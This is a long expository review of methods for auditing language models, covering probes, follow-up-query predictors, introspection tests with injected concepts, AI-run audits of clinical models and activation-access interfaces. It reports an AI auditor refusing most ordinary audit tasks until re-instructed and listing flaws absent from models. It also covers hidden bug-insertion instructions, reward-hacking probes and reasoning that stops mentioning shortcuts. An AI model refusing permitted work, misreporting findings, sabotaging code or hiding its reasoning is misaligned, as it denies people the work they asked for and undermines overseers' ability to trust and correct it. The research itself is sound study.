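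Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether models that pass such tests also represent grammaticality internally. They studied 25 open models that score above chance on minimal pairs. They averaged the last-layer states of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe direction. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, including for types of error it had not been fitted to and, to some degree, in other languages. Related properties such as plausibility could not fully explain the result. Passing the behavioural test did therefore indicate a real internal representation in these models. But since every model in the study had passed, the study cannot show whether models that fail lack the representation.

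When nobody predicted a behaviour, the auditor also has to find a hypothesis to test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this search. They sampled 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts. An AI investigator then picked out surprising behaviour and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

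In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made this error in 1 of 30 replies. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered the error, so the model seems to have relied on the names more than on the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs about one or two dollars.

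The researchers then used the experiments to test tools for explaining models. They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

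None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but seldom connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

Text-only access is therefore enough when an edited prompt can settle the question, and reading activations did not improve the predictions. The predictors were not allowed to edit activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment. The result may not extend to causes that no prompt edit can isolate, such as an unstated suspicion of being tested. Karvonen and colleagues also define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, so "It relied on the parameter names" does not describe how the network arrived at the range.

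The researchers also trained two small models, each to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour. Neither model predicted these effects better than the other model did when trained on the same data, so the researchers found no evidence that either was using information about its internals that was unavailable to the other.

### Similarity judgements

With enough similarity judgements, an auditor can try to map how a model arranges a whole set of concepts. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared such maps with the activations of eight open models, using 5,000 common English nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Each noun needed 313 trials to appear with every other noun once. In a free-association task, the model named five words for each noun, and the researchers repeated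 this 126 times.

The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they drew similar responses. They compared this measure with another, the cosine of the angle between the nouns' hidden states. The table shows the average agreement between the two measures, with three other sources of similarity for comparison.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with hidden-state similarity | Overlap in the five nearest neighbours |
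| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice by the same model | 0.43 | 20% |
| Free association by the same model | 0.18 | 18% |
| FastText, a standard set of word vectors | 0.20 | 15% |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 | 16% |
| Hidden states of the other seven models, averaged | 0.74 | 51% |

Free association did worse partly because models could answer with any word, so two nouns rarely shared many responses. But even forced choice, with about 1.5 million trials per model, explained only about 18% of the variation in hidden-state similarity (the square of the 0.43 correlation). An auditor could estimate that similarity much better by averaging activations from open models, without querying the closed model.

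That guess would miss whatever is peculiar to the closed model, which is often what the auditor wants to know. Schiekiera and colleagues used the other models and the two sets of word vectors to predict similarities between new nouns, and explained 57% of the variation. Adding the forced choices raised this by about two percentage points. Even that gain isn't guaranteed, because the linear ambiguity in the last layer allows two models to make identical choices with different angles between their hidden states.

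In another design, the auditor shows the model three items at a time and asks for the odd one out. An algorithm then places the items in a space so that the odd one tends to lie far from the other two. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) estimates that a reliable map of 128 concepts needs at least 26,900 judgements, about 8% of all possible triplets.

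An auditor who finds no structure in a small model's answers can't conclude that the structure is missing from its internal representations. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, asked models which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and compared the results with the choice most people made. In Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the hidden states of the best layer matched that choice on 80% of triplets, but the model's answers matched it on only 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, both figures were 82%.

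### Synthesised inputs

An auditor can test rival hypotheses about a model by searching for inputs on which their predictions differ. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used this approach to compare language models as accounts of human judgements. The researchers synthesised eight-word sentences on which two models disagreed, then checked which model better matched people's judgements. An auditor could similarly compare several substitute models against a closed model. The substitute that matches best may still be a poor account of the closed model. In the 2022 study, people's preferences had a consistent part that none of the models explained.

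Researchers can also synthesise metamers, which are artificial inputs optimised to produce nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen layer. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Feather and colleagues made metamers for more than a dozen image classifiers. Metamers from early layers were still somewhat recognisable to people, but those from deep layers looked like noise. The deep layers had discarded distinctions that people rely on, and tests with ordinary images could easily miss this.

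Making a metamer requires access to activations, and the usual method also needs gradients. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images that a vision model treats as the same even though they are far apart at a chosen layer. A text-only auditor could make metamers on an open model and send them to the closed one, but *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers from late layers tend to be specific to the model that produced them. If the closed model reacted differently to one, the auditor would learn only that the two models differ.

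### Which queries to send

The choice of queries can matter more than their number. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, study an auditor who has a collection of labelled models and wants to classify a new one from its replies. The labels might record whether each model's training data included politics. Suppose the models differ along r independent directions, and a random query has a probability ρ of revealing nothing about a given direction. After m queries, the probability that the auditor has missed at least one direction entirely is at most

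r·ρ^m

Helm and colleagues prove that, with enough labelled models, this expression is also an upper bound on the chance that the auditor can do no better than guess. With five directions, the auditor needs 13 queries to bring the bound below 5% when ρ = 0.7, and 90 when ρ = 0.95.

They tested the idea on models fine-tuned on political material, models with a biased sentence in their hidden instructions, and models with access to restricted company documents. In each case, they used the labelled models to estimate which queries were informative. Those queries worked better than randomly selected ones, which worked better than queries rated uninformative. For the restricted documents, ten informative queries brought the error close to zero, while about 20 uninformative ones left it above 10%.

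More queries cannot make up for too few labelled models. In a simulation with ten directions and 100 models, the auditor performed close to chance no matter how many queries it made. Outside auditors of a leading commercial model are unlikely to have even 100 labelled variants of it.

### Two audits of clinical prediction models

In November 2026, two studies tested whether an AI auditor could carry out the whole procedure on models that predict medical outcomes. In the first, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small neural networks to predict death among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The networks had 105 to 38,401 weights, and most took 20 inputs: ten clinical facts and ten invented laboratory values. Many learned from data with one planted relationship. In some datasets, the risk rose once a certain laboratory value passed 6, while in others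 it rose only when two values were both high. Null networks learned from data with no planted relationship.

The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote a substitute for each network as a sum of simple terms, including thresholds and products of two inputs. A relationship counted as recovered if the substitute gave it the right direction and at least half the strength it had in the network.

With a calculator that ran its code, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on null networks. It did as well in the runs where the calculator returned only the network's predictions (12 of the 39 and 6 of the 21) as in the runs with the weights. Without the calculator, Astra had to work from the weights as text, and on networks of 3,457 weights it found the two-value relationship in only one of three runs under the default instruction.

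Astra also audited a network trained on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. With the calculator, it identified this group almost exactly in all six runs, including three in which it had only the network's predictions. On a network trained on unbiased records, it raised one false alarm in six runs. A search script found the biased group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 rather than 65.

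Repairing the network requires the weights, and it was Astra's weakest task. Even with the calculator, Astra changed the predictions for other patients while correcting most of the group's underestimated risk.

Whether Astra attempted a task also depended on the instruction. Given the weights as text and a one-sentence default instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. Adding a paragraph that instructed it to choose the most defensible interpretation ended the refusals.

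For the second study, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used real patients and a blinded design. They trained eight models on data from the International Stroke Trial, with 25 inputs per patient. The models were logistic regressions, explainable boosting machines, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, one of each for two outcomes. The researchers then made three flawed copies of every model:

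- One underestimated the risk of a subgroup by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, which divides the odds by about 2.7.
- One reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- One had an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The 24 flawed models and the eight clean ones received random names. Astra audited each model three times and saw only predictions. A program judged its reports by rules the researchers had fixed before the first run.

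Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%). All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Astra's substitutes explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a human analyst's, but they had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42. Astra also audited two clean neural networks with access to their weights, which raised the share of variation explained only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

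Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described real effects that were smaller than the rules required, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first on the list. This ranking helps only if the model has a flaw, and Astra also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. In 11 of those 21 runs, the program could not find the first listed problem in the model.

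A faithful description of a model also includes the noise the model has learned. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs.

A script written to detect three known kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. Astra's prompt also named these three kinds, so the study doesn't show whether Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it.

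### Why language models are harder to audit this way

In the clinical studies, the auditor had a complete list of the inputs, at most 25, and could vary each one separately. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, and there is no list of the variables in them that matter. An auditor can vary something like "the user's story contradicts itself" only by changing the wording of the prompt, which changes other things too.

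The clinical models also returned exact log-odds for an array of patients in one call. An auditor who sees only text gets one refusal or answer at a time, and needs about 100 replies to estimate a refusal rate to within 10 percentage points.

The networks in the first clinical study were smooth, so nearby patients got similar predictions and a few queries revealed a lot about the points in between. Language models, however, can change their output after a trivial rewording. Karvonen and colleagues had to filter out such cases, including one where a story's protagonist changed from Sarah to Anna. But smoothness may matter less than the other differences. Gradient-boosted trees change their predictions in jumps, yet Astra found every flaw planted in them and described the trees better than it described the neural networks.

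Each planted flaw also had a short description in terms of the inputs, such as "women farmers over 65". A language model's flaw may have no such description, or may depend on a trigger phrase that could be any string. Designed inputs worked well on a language model in the randomNum case, but the investigator had already seen the error, and its cause was a few words in the prompt.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

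A substitute that predicts a model perfectly may still be wrong about how the model works. In the first clinical study, Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two networks and flipped the signs of half of them, adjusting the weights to keep the predictions the same. Astra's descriptions hardly changed. They accurately described what the networks computed but did not describe how the networks arranged the computation.

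*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a network's answers on ordinary data don't reveal which features it uses. Each image contained three handwritten digits, coloured on a scale from green to red. If the first digit was below 5, it selected the left one of the other two, and otherwise the right one. The task was to decide whether the selected digit was at least 5. In the training images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could use either shape or colour.

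Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 26% of the edits, as often as a pure colour rule's would. The networks had learned to use colour, which more images of the original kind could not have revealed because both rules give the same answer on all of them.

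The method for resolving the ambiguity starts with a set of candidate mechanisms. It repeatedly picks an edit on which the candidates disagree, observes the network's answer and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no permitted edit can distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true mechanism was in the original set, every remaining candidate matches the network on all permitted edits, within a small tolerance. The process took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

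The guarantee fails if the true mechanism was never in the set of candidates. The researchers built three networks in which one internal unit registered the first digit's colour but had no effect on the answer, because a separate route that also read the colour made the selection. In every candidate mechanism, the unit did affect the answer. The method tests only points on which the candidates differ, so it never tested this one. It still predicted the networks' behaviour correctly as long as the auditor could only edit images. But when the auditor could also set the unit directly, 97% of the audits with the widest range of edits ended in a false guarantee.

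The locksmith's model could be built in the same way. One part might represent that the user is lying, clearly enough for a probe to detect, while a separate mechanism triggers the refusal whenever two job titles conflict. If both respond to the same conversations, editing prompts can't show which one causes the refusal, and an auditor would have to change the activations to find out.

Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend also testing the surviving candidates on random interventions. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees, but these included setting the internal unit directly, which a text-only auditor cannot do.

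## Asking the model about itself, and what its answers leave out

Unlike a clinical prediction model, a language model can answer questions about itself. The auditor in the locksmith case could ask the model whether it believed the man's story, or read any reasoning it wrote before refusing. The answer or reasoning is evidence about the model's internal representations only if it depends on them, and the auditor can rarely tell whether it does from the text alone.

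### Follow-up questions as a substitute for activations

An auditor can use a model's answers without believing them. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) describes a method called QueRE, which feeds the answers to a predictor as raw data. In most of the paper's experiments, the predictor estimates whether the model has answered a question correctly.

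The model first gives an answer a to a question x. The auditor then appends a follow-up question, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" or "Are you able to explain your answer?", and records the probability that the model says "yes" rather than "no":

z_j = P(yes | x, a, q_j)

Here q_j is the j-th of about 50 follow-up questions, most of which GPT-4 wrote. The auditor asks each one separately, so the answers do not influence one another. The resulting list of probabilities takes the place of an activation vector. Sam and colleagues add a few confidence scores and, for multiple-choice questions, the probability of each answer option. They then fit a linear predictor on labelled examples.

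In the locksmith case, the labels would record which users had lied, and one of the questions might be "Is this user telling the truth?" The predictor learns from the labels how to weigh each answer, and may even treat a "yes" as evidence that the user is lying.

If the interface returns only text, the auditor can ask each question many times and count the answers. In a test on GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02.

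Sam and colleagues compared QueRE with linear predictors that used either the model's hidden state at the last token or its logits for the whole vocabulary. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models had answered correctly.

| Task | QueRE (8B / 70B) | Activations (8B / 70B) | Logits (8B / 70B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (open-ended facts) | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.67 |
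| SQuAD (open-ended reading questions) | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.86 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.94 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| DHate (classifying hate speech) | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |

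QueRE did much better on the two open-ended tasks. Activations and logits did clearly better on hate speech, and on CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande for the smaller model.

Although the model computes its answers from activations, the answers could predict better because they drew on more computation. The activation predictor had one vector from one position, while QueRE had the results of about 50 further runs in which the model reread the question and its own answer. Much of QueRE's advantage came from a single question, which asked how confident the model was after seeing its answer. On Natural Questions, the 8B model's response to it scored 0.85 by itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the activations lacked the information. A closer comparison would use a probe on the activations that follow each question.

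The advantage also shrank on commercial models. QueRE scored 0.68 on Natural Questions for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, slightly below methods that measure how much a model's repeated answers vary.

QueRE can also detect hidden instructions. Sam and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini to secretly insert bugs into code, and the predictor distinguished these versions from the normal ones with 99% and 100% accuracy. When they instead gave GPT-4o-mini a harmless instruction to be helpful and cautious, as a control, a predictor distinguished that version from the original with only 54% accuracy. But the auditor needs labelled examples of both the normal and the altered model, which are unavailable when nobody knows what the hidden instruction might be.

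QueRE's predictor uses any regularity in how the model responds, whether or not "yes" is a true statement about the model, so a good score is not evidence of introspection. When Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated text, the predictor usually did worse, but the responses still carried useful information.

### Reports of injected concepts

To check whether a model's statement about its internal state is true, researchers need to know the state independently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) does this by putting a known concept into the model's activations. Lindsey recorded the activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it answered whether it detected an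 injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey had told the model beforehand that such injections were possible.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

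In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment using 821 concepts on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) covers a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, and a version of it from which the researchers removed the direction in activation space associated with refusing requests.

| Model | Study | Detected an injection | Detected it and named the concept | False alarms |
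| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B without the refusal direction | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

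The figures for Qwen and Llama are the highest at any layer and exclude incoherent replies. Their false-alarm rates come from few trials, and zero false alarms in 30 trials is still compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

The models were much better at detecting an injection than at identifying the injected concept. Of Qwen's wrong answers about the concept, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but lack reliable access to what it is. Auditors usually want to know the content of a representation, such as "this user is lying".

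Injections can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" even on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions in Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias, but Qwen did say "yes" to absurd questions that resembled the experiment. At a layer where it detected injections well, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it said "yes" to either question, so the bias probably explains only part of the detection rate at that layer.

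Asking the model where the injection is avoids this bias. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model to pick the position or answer "none". Three open models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had chosen the concepts because they worked well in earlier trials. With no injection, the models still picked a position in 11% to 37% of trials.

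### What a denial is worth

Models often report no injection even when one has left clear traces inside them. After Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens on trials in which their models answered "no". This method applies the model's output step to earlier layers to see which token they favour. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it fell again in the last layers.

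*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model reported 0.3% of injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false positives rose by only 0.6%.

In Gemma-3-27B, the jump from 10.8% to 63.8% after the researchers removed the refusal direction suggests that training a model to refuse also suppresses accurate reports. So if a model denies having suspected the locksmith, that is weak evidence that it didn't. An auditor can try several prompts, but each one may change the false-alarm rate. Auditors with query-only access cannot measure that change for reports about internal states, because they cannot inject a known state to check the reports against.

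### Reports that need no view inside

If the model says it did suspect the locksmith, it could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, as any other reader could. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could get the right answer from the input alone.

They show that some published tests fail this requirement. In one, models had to predict how strongly their internal state favoured a fact they had learned over a contradicting claim in the prompt. Llama-3-70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time on one version of the measure. A linear classifier that saw only the input embeddings of two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% of the time.

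The text stays the same in injection experiments, so a model needs privileged access to its own internal state to detect an injection. But Singh and colleagues argue that the model may only be detecting that its state is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often misidentified these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internally caused anomaly still counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into an answer.

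The more practical problem for an audit is that the experiments tested artificially induced states, and Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that concepts could be injected, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the injected concept.

An auditor can at least check for privileged access by giving the locksmith conversation to a different model and asking it whether the first model was suspicious. If the second model is just as accurate, the first model's self-report adds nothing beyond the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with two models, each trained to predict its own behaviour, and found no sign of privileged access.

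### Written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some interfaces show it. An auditor may find the model's suspicion of the locksmith stated there without asking. But the reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. The models in Transluce's study, for example, rarely acknowledged being less suspicious of known AI researchers.

Training could also make the reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally applies to its written reasoning too, the model could learn to take fewer shortcuts or just to stop mentioning them.

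An auditor who saw only the reasoning could not tell these two outcomes apart, because the model would mention shortcuts less often in both. Auditors therefore need to ask the developer whether any training reward or penalty depended on the reasoning, even by accident.

Auditors can also compare the model's reasoning with its behaviour. If adding the remark about dentistry raises the refusal rate, they can count the refusals in which the reasoning mentions the contradiction. A low count shows that the reasoning omits a cause of the refusals. A high count is less conclusive, because the model could mention the contradiction but refuse for another reason. This test works only for causes the auditor can add to or remove from the prompt.

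### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure how much factual knowledge a model encodes beyond what its outputs express. They define knowledge by how well a scoring function ranks answers. For each question, they take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

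An external scoring function may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external function, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The researchers paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B was more likely to generate the correct answer than the incorrect one in three pairs. When asked to check each answer, it was more likely to accept the correct one in five pairs. A linear probe on its hidden states ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

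The full study used about 1,700 questions, which asked who a person's spouse was, who wrote a book, who made a product or which record label a musician was on. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three open models and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external function, in relative terms (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

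The best external function was always the model's probability of calling a proposed answer correct. An auditor can therefore recover some of the information missing from a model's answers by proposing answers and asking the model whether each one is correct.

The 40% gap may overstate what an auditor would miss. The definition covers every possible external function, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three and trained none of them. They did train the probe, on 2,000 labelled questions. A predictor like QueRE, trained on the same questions, would also count as external and might narrow the gap. But they also tried only one kind of internal function, and a better one might widen it.

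*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on four open models with the models' own explicit classifications of user requests. Each request had three yes-or-no labels: whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, for example by making a booking. On 920 test requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. When the same models were given the definitions and four examples and asked to state the labels, they got all three right 54.4% to 69.5% of the time.

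Training on the labels probably explains much of this gap too. The probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw only four. The labels also followed some fairly arbitrary rules, such as never counting "find a hotel" as changing anything, even if the user clearly meant to book one. Simple classifiers trained only on the text of the same 1,600 requests, with no access to the models, scored 83% to 86%, higher than any model's own answers.

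The gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's answers also depended on the label. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was 18 percentage points more accurate on whether a request needed outside information, but only about one point more accurate on whether the request would change something.

### The objection that the probe adds the knowledge

A critic could argue that the knowledge found in both studies is in the probe rather than the model, because a trained probe may rely on superficial cues or compute part of the answer itself. Several controls address parts of this objection.

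One control is to compare the probes with classifiers that see only the text, which set a floor of the kind Garg proposes. Choo and colleagues' probes beat the best of these classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points on ordinary requests. The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report titled "Current Stock" but already contains the number the user asks for. On these, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the best text classifier scored 39%. The activations therefore seem to contain something that those classifiers could not get from the wording. But the probes' scores fell by more than 30 points, so they had partly relied on cues that failed here.

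Another control keeps the test facts out of the probe's training data. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping questions. For marriages, they also ensured that nobody named in a training question was an answer in the test, and that nobody named in a test question was an answer in training. The probe therefore could not have learned from its training examples who makes the Volvo B58. It might still use a cue such as the word "Volvo" in the question, and a text-only classifier would help measure its reliance on such cues.

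The training examples also affect what the probe learns to detect. If the incorrect answers are ones the model would never give, the probe may learn to detect unlikely answers instead of false ones. It may also learn to detect questions the model can't answer, if most of the incorrect answers come from such questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore chose questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with an incorrect one that the same model gave when sampled again. They didn't test whether a different choice of examples would have caused these problems. Their measure also gives some protection against the second problem, because it compares answers to the same question, and a probe that detected only whether the model could answer the question would give all of them similar scores.

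These controls test whether the information is in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. For example, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected pain-related states into open models, which did not report them. A probe could still detect the injection at the point where the models gave their reports, but the paper notes that this does not show that the models used the information there.

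How much this matters depends on the auditor's claim. Hidden knowledge is by definition information that the outputs don't fully reflect, so a model can have it without using it in an answer. But an auditor who says that the model refused because it represented the locksmith as a liar needs evidence that the model used that representation when it refused.

Zou and colleagues identified 32 attention heads, which are small units within the attention steps, whose outputs seemed to determine whether a model reported that a concept had been injected into its activations. In trials with an injection, they replaced those outputs with the ones from a matching run without it. The models then answered "none" more often, although the injected concept was still in the activations. Redirecting the attention of one or two heads in a later layer also changed which position the models reported, though less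 consistently in one of the three models. This kind of test requires an interface that lets the auditor change activations.

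## Interfaces that return activations

A developer can let auditors read and change a model's activations without giving them the weights, by running the auditors' experiments on its own server. Researchers already study large open models this way. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded and runs those experiments on them.

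### Sending an experiment to the model

Suppose an auditor has found a direction φ, of length 1, that seems to encode "this user is lying". To learn whether the model uses it when refusing the locksmith, the auditor could write this experiment:

1. Run the model on the locksmith's conversation.
2. At layer 40, read the vector h at the word "locksmith".
3. Replace h with h − (φ·h)φ, which removes the part of h that points along φ.
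4. Let the model continue, and save the probability that its reply begins with "Sorry".

NNsight records these steps as a graph instead of running them immediately. The graph lists every calculation and its inputs. Some connections in the graph copy values out of the model's computation, and others write new values back in. NNsight sends the graph to the server, which inserts it into the model's computation and runs the two together. The server returns only the values the auditor marked for saving, in this case one probability. The auditor then compares it with the probability from a run without step 3.

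The graph can't contain a loop, so the auditor can't use a reading from layer 40 to change layer 10 in the same run. Otherwise, NNsight allows nearly anything a researcher could do on a local copy, including computing gradients. In one example from the paper, three lines of code set three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to a fixed value, and the model completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

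Many researchers can share one loaded model because their experiments never permanently change it. Running the whole experiment on the server, as NDIF does, also saves time. Petals, an earlier service, sends hidden states to the user's computer, where the user edits them and sends them back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF and Petals ran a model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations.

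### Closed models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a key limitation of NDIF is that it doesn't give access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. They argue that companies could adopt the same design and still keep their weights secret. A company would need stricter controls than a host of open models does, because NNsight users can work with a copy of the parameters, and the server would have to stop them from saving that copy.

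It is unclear whether any developer had offered a closed frontier model through such an interface by late 2026. OpenAI has given outsiders a different route to its models' internals. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations and lists protocols that include a secure on-site environment. Researchers from one of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, will work inside OpenAI and "use the Goodfire platform to analyze model internals", according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

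Goodfire's main task is to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings go primarily to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers consider the programme as a whole far short of what the company had promised. The arrangement gives selected people inside the company access to a closed model's activations, but it gives outside auditors no interface to query.

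### What each method needs

The access an auditor needs depends on the method. For several methods, the server can run the steps that require the weights and return only the result.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Activations with labels | A score for one property | Reading one layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Very many activations, without labels | A dictionary of features | Reading one layer in bulk |
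| Logit lens | Activations from any layer | The tokens that layer favours | Reading, plus the output matrix and final normalisation step |
| Steering | A direction and a strength | A changed reply | Changing activations |
| Attribution | A chosen output, such as the logit of "Sorry" | An estimate of how much each activation contributed to it | Gradients |
| Activation oracle, once trained | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Reading, plus the use of the oracle |
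| Training an activation oracle | Activations, questions and correct answers | The oracle | A copy of the target's weights, or the developer's help |

A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector at a token. After fitting w and b, the auditor can send them to the server and get back one score per token. A probe takes little enough compute to run continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is graded.

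A sparse autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths f = ReLU(E·h + b) from an activation h, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the activation as ĥ = D·f + c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The auditor can train the autoencoder on a separate computer without the target model's weights, but only after downloading a large collection of activations.

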